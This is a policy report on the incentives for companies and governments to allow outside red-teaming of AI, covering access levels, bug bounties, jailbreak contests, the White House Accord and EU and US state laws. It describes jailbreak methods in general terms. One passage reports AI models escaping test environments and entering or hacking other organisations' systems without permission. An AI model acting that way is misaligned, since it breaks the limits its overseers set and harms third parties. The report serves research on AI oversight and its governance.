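# Will companies and governments commit to red-teaming AI in the public interest? The incentives for and against

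## What red-teaming is, and what would make it serve the public

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. In artificial intelligence, people or other AI models usually try to get a chatbot to produce something its developer meant to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or a stranger's private data. Developers already do much of this themselves. It is harder to say whether they will let outsiders do it for the public's benefit, and whether governments will ensure that they do, partly because of the word "red-teaming" itself.

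### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice itself to this game. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it had teams act as attackers against classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon created formal red teams to argue against its planners' prevailing view.

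So the older practice dealt with assumptions and organisations as much as with locks and passwords. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people about how the method moved into AI, and some of those with a security background were unhappy with the result. One said his job as a red-teamer had been to tell the client it needed a risk assessment, never to attack models.

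Attacking models is nonetheless most of what AI red-teamers now do. In the typical exercise described by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy as they go. A tester seeking a recipe for a nerve agent might ask outright, then pose as a safety inspector, then try a language in which the model has had little training. The tester records what worked, and the developer can then retrain the model or add a filter. This work is increasingly automated. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) sorted 104 research papers by method and found 42 that used AI to write attacks or spot failures, compared with 20 that relied on human effort alone.

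### How it differs from a benchmark and from an audit

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes benchmark evaluations as assessing a model's outputs against fixed test sets. Because the tests are fixed, models can be ranked by their scores. A red-teamer instead chooses each question based on the last answer, and the result is often an example rather than a score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls this use of red-teaming a type of "existence proof", meaning that it shows a bad behaviour can happen, sometimes one that nobody had thought to look for. Some teams report the share of their attacks that succeeded, but two such figures are comparable only if the exercises were designed to measure the same thing.

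Red-teaming can prove that a model has a flaw, but not that it has none. If ten testers find nothing in a week, the model may still have flaws they missed. CSET calls red-teaming results a snapshot under specific conditions, and notes that people nevertheless tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe.

An audit aims to provide that kind of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, activities, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. A red-teamer tries to get the model to help with a cyberattack, whereas an auditor might ask whether the company ran the cyberattack tests it described, who saw the results and what they did next. Feffer and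 colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that treating red-teaming as an audit makes people share less about possible weaknesses. This is plausible, because staff who expect a verdict have a reason to keep quiet. The two can still work together, and Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing at the core of any audit that deals with security or misuse.

### A loose word

Feffer and colleagues also compared six exercises: five that Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic ran on their own systems, and the public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. The exercises had little in common. One looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. In two cases, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdsourced testers in other exercises had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some of them kept returning to whichever kind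 of harm was easiest to produce. The organisers of three exercises published examples of the bad behaviour they had found, and one of those three released all 38,961 of its attacks. Every exercise found problems, but none led a developer to hold back a model.

The study covers only six cases, and companies chose what to disclose about them, so it is better evidence of what the public could learn in 2023 than of everything developers did. In every case, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had missed. Feffer and colleagues do not dismiss the method, but they argue that using it as a reply to every worry about AI "verges on security theater". Later work suggests that red-teaming practice is still loose. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that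 red-teaming depends on the tester's skill and frequently lacks rigour.

This matters when judging a promise, because a company that has pledged to "red-team" its models can keep its word with either six months of specialist work or an afternoon of testing by interns.

### Who tests, and what they can see

A developer's own staff know the model best and usually have the most access to it. But they work for the company that wants to sell it, and Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend something as drastic as blocking a release. External red-teaming is done by people who are not on the developer's staff. Companies contract individual specialists or an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews safety practices, such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for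 AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Independent researchers often have no agreement with the developer. They test the product that any customer can use, and they risk a closed account or a lawsuit unless the developer or the law offers a safe harbour, which protects good-faith testers who follow set rules.

Public red-teaming also includes ordinary users or groups that a system affects. The case for it starts with a gap in experts' knowledge. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues.

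What any of these people can find depends on what the developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of access.

| Level of access | What the tester gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions in, answers out | Shows what a determined customer could obtain |
| Grey-box | Part of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities behind its choice of words | Opens the way to more methods of attack |
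| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) | Permits the deepest technical analysis |
| Outside-the-box | Company documents, source code, training data, logs, and versions of the model without the usual safeguards | Lets the tester check the developer's own account |

The first three levels build on one another. The fourth is independent of them, since a person can read a company's incident log without access to the weights. Writers define the levels slightly differently. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sometimes counts the model's written reasoning as part of black-box access.

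That paper also explains why the lowest level is so limiting. There are far too many possible prompts to cover by sampling, so a result depends heavily on which tricks the tester tries. If testers can use only the released product, its safeguards can also hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may leave too few answers for sound statistics. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outsiders nonetheless mostly get black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and that pre-release access had rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

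### Three questions about any programme

Deep access makes for better testing, but whom the testing serves depends on who chooses what is tested, who pays, and who learns the results. In the rest of this report, testing is in the public interest when the developer does not have sole control over the questions, the funding and the results, and the public can use the findings.

The choice of subject matters because somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. Friedler, Singh and colleagues observe in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red-teaming works best where everyone can agree that the tester has found a flaw. Anyone would count a leaked credit card number as a flaw. But people can dispute whether a model treats people fairly, so the person who writes that test has real power over the outcome. Money matters because a tester who hopes for another contract has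 a reason to soften criticism. Developers have some good grounds for keeping results secret, since others could copy a published attack. Redaction, the removal of confidential material before a report comes out, can address that risk, but it can also be used to hide findings that are merely embarrassing.

Three invented programmes show how the answers can come apart.

Suppose a developer hires fifteen virologists and security specialists for three months, gives them a version of the model without safeguards, and forbids them by contract to discuss their findings. They may well discover more dangerous flaws than anyone else could. But the developer chose the subjects, paid the testers and received the report, while the launch announcement tells the public only that outside experts took part. The testing may make the product safer, but it is not in the public interest as defined above, because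 nobody outside the company can use the findings or tell whether the company acted on them.

Now suppose a state institute has the same model for three weeks before release. Taxpayers fund the work and the institute's scientists design the tests, so the developer controls neither. But the institute has its own priorities. If it answers to a security ministry, it will probably examine weapons and hacking but not how the model ranks job applicants. Ministers and the developer get the full report, and the public gets a summary. If access is voluntary, the developer can refuse it next time, and the institute's scientists will have that in mind when they write their report.

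The last programme is a weekend event in a college hall, where six hundred residents take turns testing several chatbots in 50-minute slots. A charity pays for the hall, and the organisers publish every conversation a month later, which makes this easily the best of the three programmes at publishing results. But the organisers agreed the list of tasks with the developers beforehand, so if a chatbot has bungled a woman's benefits claim, she finds no task that fits her complaint. People in the hall see only questions and answers, and 50 minutes is too short for a difficult attack.

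None of the three does well on every count, but small changes would shift the verdicts. The virologists' contract would serve the public much better if it let them publish once the developer had had ninety days to fix what they found. Publishing the results is probably the most important change, because an unpublished report is of no use to the public, whereas readers can allow for bias in one that a company paid for.

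### What it means to commit

Commitments to such testing vary in strength. The weakest is a statement, such as a chief executive telling a conference that outside scrutiny is vital. The company can drop it later with only some embarrassment. A signed pledge or a published policy is firmer, since anyone can compare the text with the company's conduct. A contract binds the developer to a particular tester, but usually only the parties can enforce it, and Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluations almost always run under confidential terms negotiated case by case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a tester who says nothing found nothing or had no right to speak. Publishing the contract's terms removes that doubt. The strongest commitment is a legal duty with penalties, because it still binds a company that no longer wants the testing.

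Government commitments also vary in strength, and they can be reversed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required certain developers to share red-teaming results with the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Singh and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to disclose their measures for adversarial testing. As a statute, the Act is harder to undo than an executive order. Legal force doesn't guarantee rigorous testing, though, because a law with heavy fines could still require only that a company test itself and file the paperwork.

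Companies and governments are still making these choices in December 2026. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary agreement, on 29 September. Some developers have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access like that of employees, on terms that each developer negotiates. Few people in the field object to outside testing in principle. In one survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that leading laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) found few attempts to run large programmes of public testing. People who want to close this gap between support and practice disagree about how. Some expect developers to open up voluntarily, because customers, investors and insurers will reward it.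 Others think that only law will keep them open once testing becomes costly or inconvenient. A third camp would have governments do the testing themselves, and a fourth would give the work to users and to the groups that AI systems affect.

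## The view that companies will accept outside testing without being forced

People who expect developers to accept outside testing voluntarily argue from self-interest. A dangerous flaw hurts the company that sold the model, so the company has a reason to pay somebody to find it first. White House officials made roughly this argument in 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes one who said that the companies had the most expertise and that, if they found the situation so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The official also said that the people running the companies "are not 12-year-olds".

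Supporters of this view can argue that a company that wants to know what is wrong with its model will give testers its logs, its training data and a version without safeguards, whereas a company obeying an order may hand over the minimum and send a lawyer to every interview. Voluntary testing can also change as quickly as the models do, because nobody has to amend a statute. Companies can also have more than one motive for accepting testing, so a developer that doesn't care about its reputation may still agree to it to reduce its insurance bill.

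### Finding the flaw first

A developer that learns of a flaw before release can retrain the model, add a filter or delay the launch. After release, customers have built products on the model, people are sharing the trick that exploits the flaw, and a fix may cause other problems. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't fix the copies people have kept. Outside testers help before release because they don't share the staff's assumptions about what the model would never do.

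Several AI companies disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The Claude models did this during testing, so testing early does not guarantee that harm will be avoided. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the executives already had the kind of information that a test would supply, and the prospect of embarrassment did not make them act on it. They might have found an outside tester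 harder to ignore, but probably only if somebody else had seen the tester's report.

Many developers already pay outsiders who find flaws in their products, through "bug bounties". The company lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for, outsiders report what they find privately, and the company pays according to how serious the flaw is. This is cheap, since the company owes nothing to people who find nothing. OpenAI opened a bounty in April 2023 with a top reward of $20,000 and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. Those sums were for traditional security holes, such as a way into other customers' accounts. The original rules excluded "jailbreaks", the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Google also excluded jailbreaks from the separate AI bounty it set up in October 2025, which offered up to $30,000 for the best reports on its main products. It asked people to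 report jailbreaks through the products themselves.

Developers have tended to run narrower contests for jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a filter that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people took part, four of them got through all eight levels, and one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic paid out $55,000. In an earlier round, 183 participants had spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype and found no universal jailbreak. The prototype was stricter and refused far too many harmless questions, so the two rounds aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a company learns something by letting more people in. Later in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI chose the participants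 from applicants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements.

Bounties are good evidence that developers will let outsiders attack their products without a law requiring it. They are weaker evidence that developers will accept testing in the public interest, because the company decides which flaws count, sets the payment and usually keeps the reports to itself. For example, there may be no bounty for discovering that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Bengali than in English.

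### What customers, insurers and investors can ask for

A bank that wants an AI model to read loan applications can't inspect the model, but it can ask the seller for an outsider's report and go to a competitor if there isn't one. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that executives choosing a supplier need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Her firm sells such assessments, so she isn't neutral about their importance. But business buyers of ordinary software already regularly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a supplier's controls over data. The accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC now offer to combine that examination with a certificate for AI agents, which includes technical tests repeated every quarter.

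Brundage and colleagues make a broader commercial case. They argue that the lack of outside scrutiny holds back the use of AI where mistakes have serious consequences, so credible audits would enlarge the developers' market. They also want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. Supporters of voluntary testing can accept such requirements, because no developer has to sell to a government.

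But customers mostly ask about harms that would affect them. A bank will want to know whether the model leaks account numbers or invents a borrower's income. It has little commercial reason to care whether the model would help a stranger design a pathogen, and it is unlikely to pay extra for a report on that.

Insurers have a wider interest, because an insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits bears part of the cost of a flaw, including harm to people who never bought the product. It can charge less to a developer that passes an outside test, or refuse to cover one that won't take it. Car insurers did something comparable when they paid for crash tests. But an insurer can only bargain over a risk it knows it covers. Insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge a quick answer, whichever way it goes. Until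 then, a developer may think its general policy covers an AI accident while the insurer thinks it doesn't, and neither has priced the risk. If the policy clearly excluded AI, the developer would look for a special policy, whose seller could insist on tests. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to buy from frontier companies only if they have explicit cover for AI risks.

Insurance probably works best for mid-sized accidents. Insurers set premiums from past losses, but there are no past losses for the worst things a frontier model might do, and no insurer could pay for them.

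Investors matter most when a company is about to list on a stock exchange. The company must then describe its risks to investors, who may sue if the description misleads them, and its directors can rely on an outside report. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would put off listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

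Altman's remark is about the best evidence that a listing can make a company think about safety. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could raise money without waiting for that confidence. Anthropic's warning is also ambiguous evidence, because disclosing a danger in a prospectus protects a company from the charge that it hid the danger, whether or not anyone has measured it.

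### Staff, and the laws that might come instead

Few people can build a frontier model, and every developer wants them. Some chose their employer partly for its promises about safety. If the company refuses outside testing, they can leave, talk to a newspaper, or even go to work for the testers. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently moved to METR. It is hard to tell how much these options influence companies. Staff who own shares in a company that is about to list also have a financial reason to want the next model released on time.

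Companies may also accept testing to keep legislators from imposing something stricter. A politician who wants a licensing law has a harder case to make if the industry can point to auditors and board committees. If legislators write the law anyway, they may well copy what companies already do, which suits the companies that did it first.

This motive is only as strong as the threat of regulation. Curi described a general consensus in mid-September 2026 that Washington was unlikely to act soon, and President Trump had pushed back on calls for new safety rules. A company that took both at face value had little regulation to head off. The motive can also expire, since a company that makes a promise in order to stop a bill loses that reason to keep the promise once the bill is dead.

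### Why silence might look like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, sellers who can prove the quality of their products will disclose it fully without being forced, because buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide (Grossman, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981; Milgrom, *Good News and Bad News*, 1981).

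Suppose ten developers have each had a model tested, and the scores run from 1 to 10. At first nobody publishes. Buyers can't tell the models apart, so they treat each as average, a 5.5. The developers that scored 6 or more would look better if they published, so they do. Buyers now know that the silent developers scored between 1 and 5, which averages 3, so the ones with 4 and 5 publish as well. The average of those left is 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, and then the one with a 2. Only the developer with the lowest score stays silent, and everyone can work out what that score is.

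If the AI market worked like this, one or two confident companies could start a chain that led the whole industry to publish its results. But Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning requires that publishing does the seller little harm, that buyers know each seller has a result, that they can check and compare the results, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. Frontier AI fits none of these conditions well. Publishing can do harm because attackers can use the details, and a developer with a middling result may prefer to keep quiet. Buyers often don't know which tests a company has run, so when it says nothing, they can't tell whether it skipped a test or did badly on it. A company that expects a bad result can avoid it by never commissioning the test, and knowing about a flaw can count against the company in a lawsuit. Red-teaming also tends to produce examples rather than the kind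 of score that buyers would need to compare companies.

Ordinary buyers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Alan Mathios, in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), studied sales of salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels voluntarily, but most of the fattiest did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to be labeled, which means shoppers had not taken a missing label as a strong enough sign of high fat. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found the same mistake in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). When the other side withheld information, participants guessed that it was better than it was.

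The argument that companies will accept outside testing voluntarily is most convincing when their customers are large businesses, because a business with a security department is harder to fool than an individual consumer. Even then, the argument applies only to the harms those customers care about.

### The race to release

Testing takes time, and a rival may release first in the meantime. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out this objection in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Every developer might prefer that all of them take care, but one that does so alone can lose customers and investment to the others. Each therefore has a reason to take less care, even if none of them wants everyone to do so.

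Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought the race could be avoided. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so, when they share in the gains, when a company that cooperates loses little if another cheats, when cheating brings little advantage, and when a failure hurts everyone. Only some of these conditions held in 2026. A scandal at one developer damaged the rest, but companies had little trust in each other, and the White House official Curi quotes complained that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything".

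Those who expect voluntary testing have a good reply to the objection. A joint promise to test removes the penalty for going first, because no company loses much by waiting for its test if every rival waits too.

In an invented example, a developer is considering an outside test that has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Without the test, the flaw would have a 50% chance of coming to light after release and costing the firm $500 million. The firm can fix 80% of the flaws that testers find, so the test avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $500 million, or $40 million. Customers' trust is worth another $10 million. The firm must weigh this $50 million benefit against the price of the test, the expected damage from bad publicity, and the business it loses through delay, which is large if rivals go ahead and small if they wait.

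| Amounts in $ million | Firm tests alone | All rivals test and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | 40 | 40 |
| Customer trust | 10 | 10 |
| **Total benefit** | **50** | **50** |
| Price of the test | 5 | 5 |
| Expected bad publicity | 10 | 10 |
| Delay | 70 | 10 |
| **Total cost** | **85** | **25** |

The firm refuses the test when acting alone, because it would pay $85 million for something worth $50 million. It accepts the test as part of a joint promise and comes out $25 million ahead, although the flaw and the firm's character are the same in both cases.

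The promise does have to be believable. Delay costs the firm $70 million if its rivals release anyway and $10 million if they wait, so on these figures it needs to think there is at least a 58% chance that they will wait. The firm would also do better to break the promise itself if it could earn more than $25 million by releasing while the others wait.

Now suppose that the flaw, if it comes to light after release, also does $2 billion of harm to other people, which the firm doesn't have to pay for. The test has the same 8% chance of preventing that harm, which adds $160 million to its benefit and brings the total to $210 million. For society, the test is then worth its $85 million cost even if the firm tests alone. (The true cost to society is probably lower, since some of the $70 million is business that a rival picks up.) But the firm still refuses, because the test would cost it $85 million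 and its own share of the benefit is only $50 million.

Here the joint promise gets the test done even though the firm never considers the $2 billion, but it would fail with a more expensive test. If deeper access and a longer investigation raised the price from $5 million to $35 million, the firm would refuse the test even if every rival waited too, because testing would cost it $55 million in all, against $50 million for not testing. The benefit to everyone would still be $210 million. Companies that promise each other to test will tend to agree on the amount of testing that suits them.

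### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the heads of several developers were openly discussing outside checks but had not agreed on who should do them. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which some observers thought unlikely because the laboratories compete so fiercely. OpenAI identified six new incidents and published a voluntary scheme for reporting such cases, with third-party auditors for the complicated ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been calling for a slowdown. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill".

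The agreement that followed came largely from the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a state dinner at which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, began thinking about a pact. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he talked to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who was seated next to him, then to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang helped to gather support, and he and administration officials reportedly helped word the agreement.

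President Trump signed the Accord that day. (The "super intelligence" in its full name is the term he has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang also signed, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but neither company signed.

The Accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. It states that companies training and deploying frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Some press reports overstated this as a requirement. For example, the news agency story in Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), describes the document as a mandate. The signatories did go beyond advice in the closing lines, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing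 this" whether or not the law requires it. They also accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the steps into law.

The original text gave no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates from the White House's statement.

| Layer | What a company should have | Date agreed in December |
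|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and measures to stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
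| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independent assessments of whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they reveal | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This is an impressive result for anyone who believes in voluntary testing. Six fierce competitors accepted outside assessment within about a week of one executive suggesting it, when no federal law seemed near. Two months later they set dates for it. Zuckerberg, who called the Accord "a start", gave the need for public confidence as a reason for it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

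The outside assessment is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor's task is to assess whether the company's own controls are working, which an accountant could do from the paperwork without anyone attacking the model. Desai objects that the Accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

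The Accord also does not require a company to publish what the auditor finds. The reports go to the board committee. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence, but if the reports stay private, the public can base that confidence only on knowing that they exist. Under the Accord, the developer controls the questions, the money and the results unless it chooses to go further.

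The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei was more guarded, telling reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The task force has since tried to sound firmer. When it began work in October, it told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A Semafor report said the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that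 the companies also promised to publish, by the end of the year, a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter, but that the consequences of falling short remain unclear.

Deadlines make the promise easier to check, since by New Year's Day each company will either have hired an auditor or not. They do less to reduce the pressure to race, because the Accord sets no date for the auditors to finish and doesn't require a company to hold back a model until they have. In the invented example, all six firms would now pay the $5 million for the test, but each would still have to worry about the $70 million cost of the delay.

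## The view that only law will hold companies to outside testing

A company that misses the Accord's deadlines faces no penalty, which people who want a law consider reason enough not to rely on the deadlines. They accept that companies often have good motives for testing, but they expect companies to set those motives aside when testing would hurt their business most, such as when an outsider finds a flaw in a finished model a week before a rival's launch.

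People who hold this view object mainly that the harm from a company's mistake can fall on others. If a model helps somebody shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on patients, who had no say in how much the developer spent on testing. Governor JB Pritzker made this argument when he signed an AI safety law in Illinois in July 2026, warning against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

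Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii expects a stock-market listing to make a company less careful, while supporters of voluntary testing hope it will make the company more careful. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes him asking the Senate whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves or try to raise the value of their shares. Brundage and colleagues also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how self-checking has gone in other industries.

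A law can also cover everyone who sells in a territory, including companies that have promised nothing. Only six companies signed the Accord, so a seventh that trains a frontier model next year would have no obligations under it. However, a law can do little about a foreign developer that posts its model's weights online.

Current laws do much less than a law could. Most require companies to describe their testing, but few require them to allow any testing by outsiders.

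### Europe's duty to test

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to red-team. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

But the Act lets a company do this testing itself. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The duty to bring in outsiders, Europe's most specific commitment to external red-teaming, comes from the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show it some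 other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions. The company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is at least about as safe in that respect as an earlier model whose risks it has assessed. It can also skip outside testing if it started looking for evaluators early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

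Both exceptions are sensible, but a reluctant company could use either to avoid outside testing. The developer is the first to judge whether its new model resembles the old one, and a public call for testers that offers a low fee and requires strict secrecy may well attract nobody. The main safeguard is that a company that leaves out outside testers must justify this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

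The Code also requires signatories to allow testing after release, with the same exception for similarly safe models. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. That is much more than the black-box access most outsiders have had. The full report goes to the AI Office, but companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

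Only the Commission can enforce these duties. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, the Commission had held the power to fine for four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will read the exceptions.

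### California and New York: a duty to disclose

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires no outside testing. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a company can comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

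The law is also narrow in scope. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, certain autonomous crimes or a model that escapes control. That definition excludes a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad advice about their benefits.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stronger than the final one, and its 2024 predecessor, SB 1047, was stronger still. SB 1047 would have required safeguards and outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Newsom vetoed it. The July analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the version of SB 53 that reached the Assembly the next summer. That version would have required developers to disclose when outside testers got the model,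 how much access they had, and whether the company had limited what they could tell the public or the government. It would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop evaluators from taking information to the state's Attorney General. Committee amendments added a yearly audit, which would have started only in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

By September, legislators had removed most of this from the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to a second analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped the audits, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also reduced the details of testers' access to the single phrase about how far evaluators were involved.

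The lost disclosures may matter more than the lost audits. Readers would have learned from them whether the testers had the model for four days or four months and whether they were free to publish their findings, and a company could have disclosed those facts at almost no cost.

New York followed a similar path with its RAISE Act. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it uses the same basic template as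 California's law, so it too mainly requires disclosure.

New York also seems to have dropped an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state initially passed something similar to the audit rule that Illinois later adopted. As of July 2026, however, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in New York's or California's law.

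### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois goes further in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but can require auditors to read it on the premises without taking notes. The audit report must describe the method, any conflicts of interest, any material departure from the law and the quality of the developer's internal controls.

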